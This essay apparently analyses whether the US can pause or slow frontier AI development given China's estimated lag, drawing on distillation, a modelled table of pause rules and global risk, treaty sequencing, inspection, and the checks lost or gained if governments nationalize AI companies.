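Chinese models seem to be seven to nine months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An American government tester put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that it did worse on private tests than DeepSeek had reported (*China is falling behind in the AI race*, from The Decoder). Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export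 controls and a crackdown on copying (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

The gap looks much smaller in test scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, a record low. But a few points can represent months of work. In early 2026, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, equivalent to four months.

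The gap also varies by skill. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on British and American government tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real lead is probably longer. But it could shrink quickly. Officials told Axios that Chinese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

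How well Chinese developers could do without new American models depends on how much they now copy from American models. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that this saves Chinese companies compute, because American computers produce the training data. Once one Chinese company has copied a capability, others can distil it from that company's model. The Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

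Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether copying explains most of Chinese developers' progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and nearly all AI companies practise distillation. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so some of the Chinese developers' progress must come from something other than compute. That could be better methods of their own as well as copying.

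Gan assumes that a follower is six months behind and guesses that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, then calculates from this that 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying. A follower that copies a lot slows down as it runs out of things to copy. In a simpler version of the model, with the 12 months unchanged, the share would be 94% for a four-month gap, 58% for an eight-month gap, and about 70% for Epoch's average gap of seven months.

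American companies could keep more models private during a pause, which would make distillation harder but theft more attractive. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China has to steal an unavailable model to find out what it can do.

China might not race to the front even if it could. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that Chinese leaders do not really believe in recursive self-improvement and plan to follow a year or two behind, then win by putting AI into robots, drones and other practical uses. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese developers focus on efficiency and physical applications, partly because they lack compute and money and partly because Beijing wants them to.

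If this is right, China has less to gain from breaking a pause, but also less reason to let in inspectors to get one. Its strategy could change if it caught up and no longer had a leader to follow.

The last premise has had the least scrutiny. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* lists five uncertainties that affect the argument, including how fast AI takes off and how hard it is to align. If progress is about to become very fast, both a small lead and the danger of racing matter much more.

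The argument is strong against a long American stop but weak against a delay of weeks. In Gan's model, a leader that stops entirely stays ahead for 12 months, while one that spends only about 0.85% of its compute on capability research stays ahead until the end of the takeoff period. However, the best common rule for three companies with no foreign rival left just 0.06% of compute for capability research, and at that pace the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

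### How domestic rules change the global risk

Gan's model allows for the point made by Lifland and colleagues that an American slowdown would slow China too, since the follower then has less to copy. Some domestic rules still make a catastrophe more likely:

| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Global risk if the danger continues until both finish |
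|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Companies may use only older models for AI research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety, the rest for customers | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| A 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

The three middle rules closely resemble options that Lifland and colleagues proposed. Their ideal option, a ceiling on risk, does worst here. If the leading country had no rival, the ceiling would cut its own risk from 75% to 65%, and the limit to older models would cut it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower, which Gan assumes learns about safety half as fast, then almost catches up and adds its own risk. Dividing up compute works better because it spreads the delay over the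 whole period.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when the first country finishes its programme. In Gan's main case, that country ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. A late delay by the leader therefore keeps the follower's more dangerous programme running for longer. If the follower instead continues until it also finishes, the ceiling and the limit to older models no longer raise the risk, but no American rule alone brings it below 67%.

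Gan also assumes that the follower keeps racing no matter what the leader does, whereas Lifland and colleagues hope to turn American rules into international ones. If American restraint persuaded China to slow down, Gan's figures would be too pessimistic. If China copies less than Gan assumes, American restraint would slow China less.

In Gan's model, if better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%. Anthropic thinks that stopping chip smuggling and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help safety talks with Chinese experts. The lead might also make China less willing to agree to a pause that would freeze the gap. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, the Chinese scholar Xiao warns that national security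 barriers could stifle AI development around the world.

### Which agreement should come first

Amodei puts China last in his three steps, although he says they need not go strictly in that order. AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, instead starts with the United States and China, which agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Serious domestic regulation comes only after the two countries have begun to coordinate. But Lifland and colleagues, who work on the project, now say it may be good to start with domestic rules and move to international ones as early as possible.

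Domestic inspection could also make a treaty possible. Scher and Thiergart point out that many methods of checking companies would also work on countries, so governments should develop them even if they never sign a treaty. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build this capacity together. But the Chinese government has little reason to trust METR's staff at Anthropic, and a state with a skilled intelligence service might evade methods that work on companies.

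An American pacing law would show China that Washington can deliver what it promises. It would also give away a concession that China might have offered something for. Congress could avoid this by writing a law that takes effect only when China adopts similar limits. If the danger were too urgent to wait for China, the law could start immediately and expire after, say, six months unless China had adopted similar limits.

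Inspection could come before either version of a pause, because it would barely slow companies down. The two governments would need to accept speed limits in exchange for each other's. Following this order would still take time, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that export controls and very strong security might let the United States manage without a treaty in the short term.

### When a government takes over its AI companies

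The distinction between company and state agreements would disappear if governments ran AI development themselves. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists a new Manhattan Project to beat China among the plans people have proposed. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* claims that China is already taking steps towards nationalization, but the institute is a partisan source. The House committee describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state money, which is state direction rather than ownership.

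A president acting alone probably could not seize AI companies. In 1952 Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. But the government can direct a company without owning it. In 2025 it obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto some of the company's decisions.

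Nationalization would remove many of the checks on a private company:

- Customers and investors could no longer withdraw their money.
- Antitrust law would not apply to the government's own programme, and victims would find it harder to sue.
- Whistleblowers would lose some protections, and outside evaluators would need security clearances.
- Researchers could not easily take secret work to a competitor.

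State control of AI development would make a pause easier to keep in some ways, because a state programme would not break one to avoid bankruptcy and its staff could not easily continue the work elsewhere. But the government would be judging the safety of its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger, and many later developed cancer. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because promoting an industry conflicted with regulating it.

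China would lose different checks, since its courts and investors already have less power over the state. Outsiders can currently download and test many of China's best models, but a state programme that kept its models secret would end that access.

New checks would also appear. Congress could cut an American programme's budget and question its managers in secret hearings, and voters could remove the president. In China, party leaders might supervise the programme closely for fear that whoever controlled it could challenge them. If each country had a single programme, its companies would no longer race one another. A government also could not blame a breach on a company it had failed to control, so its rival would know whom to punish.

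How well these checks worked would depend heavily on what the leaders wanted. A president could keep a pause by stopping the whole programme with one order, but one who wanted to break it could classify the work, and the people best placed to object would be government employees.
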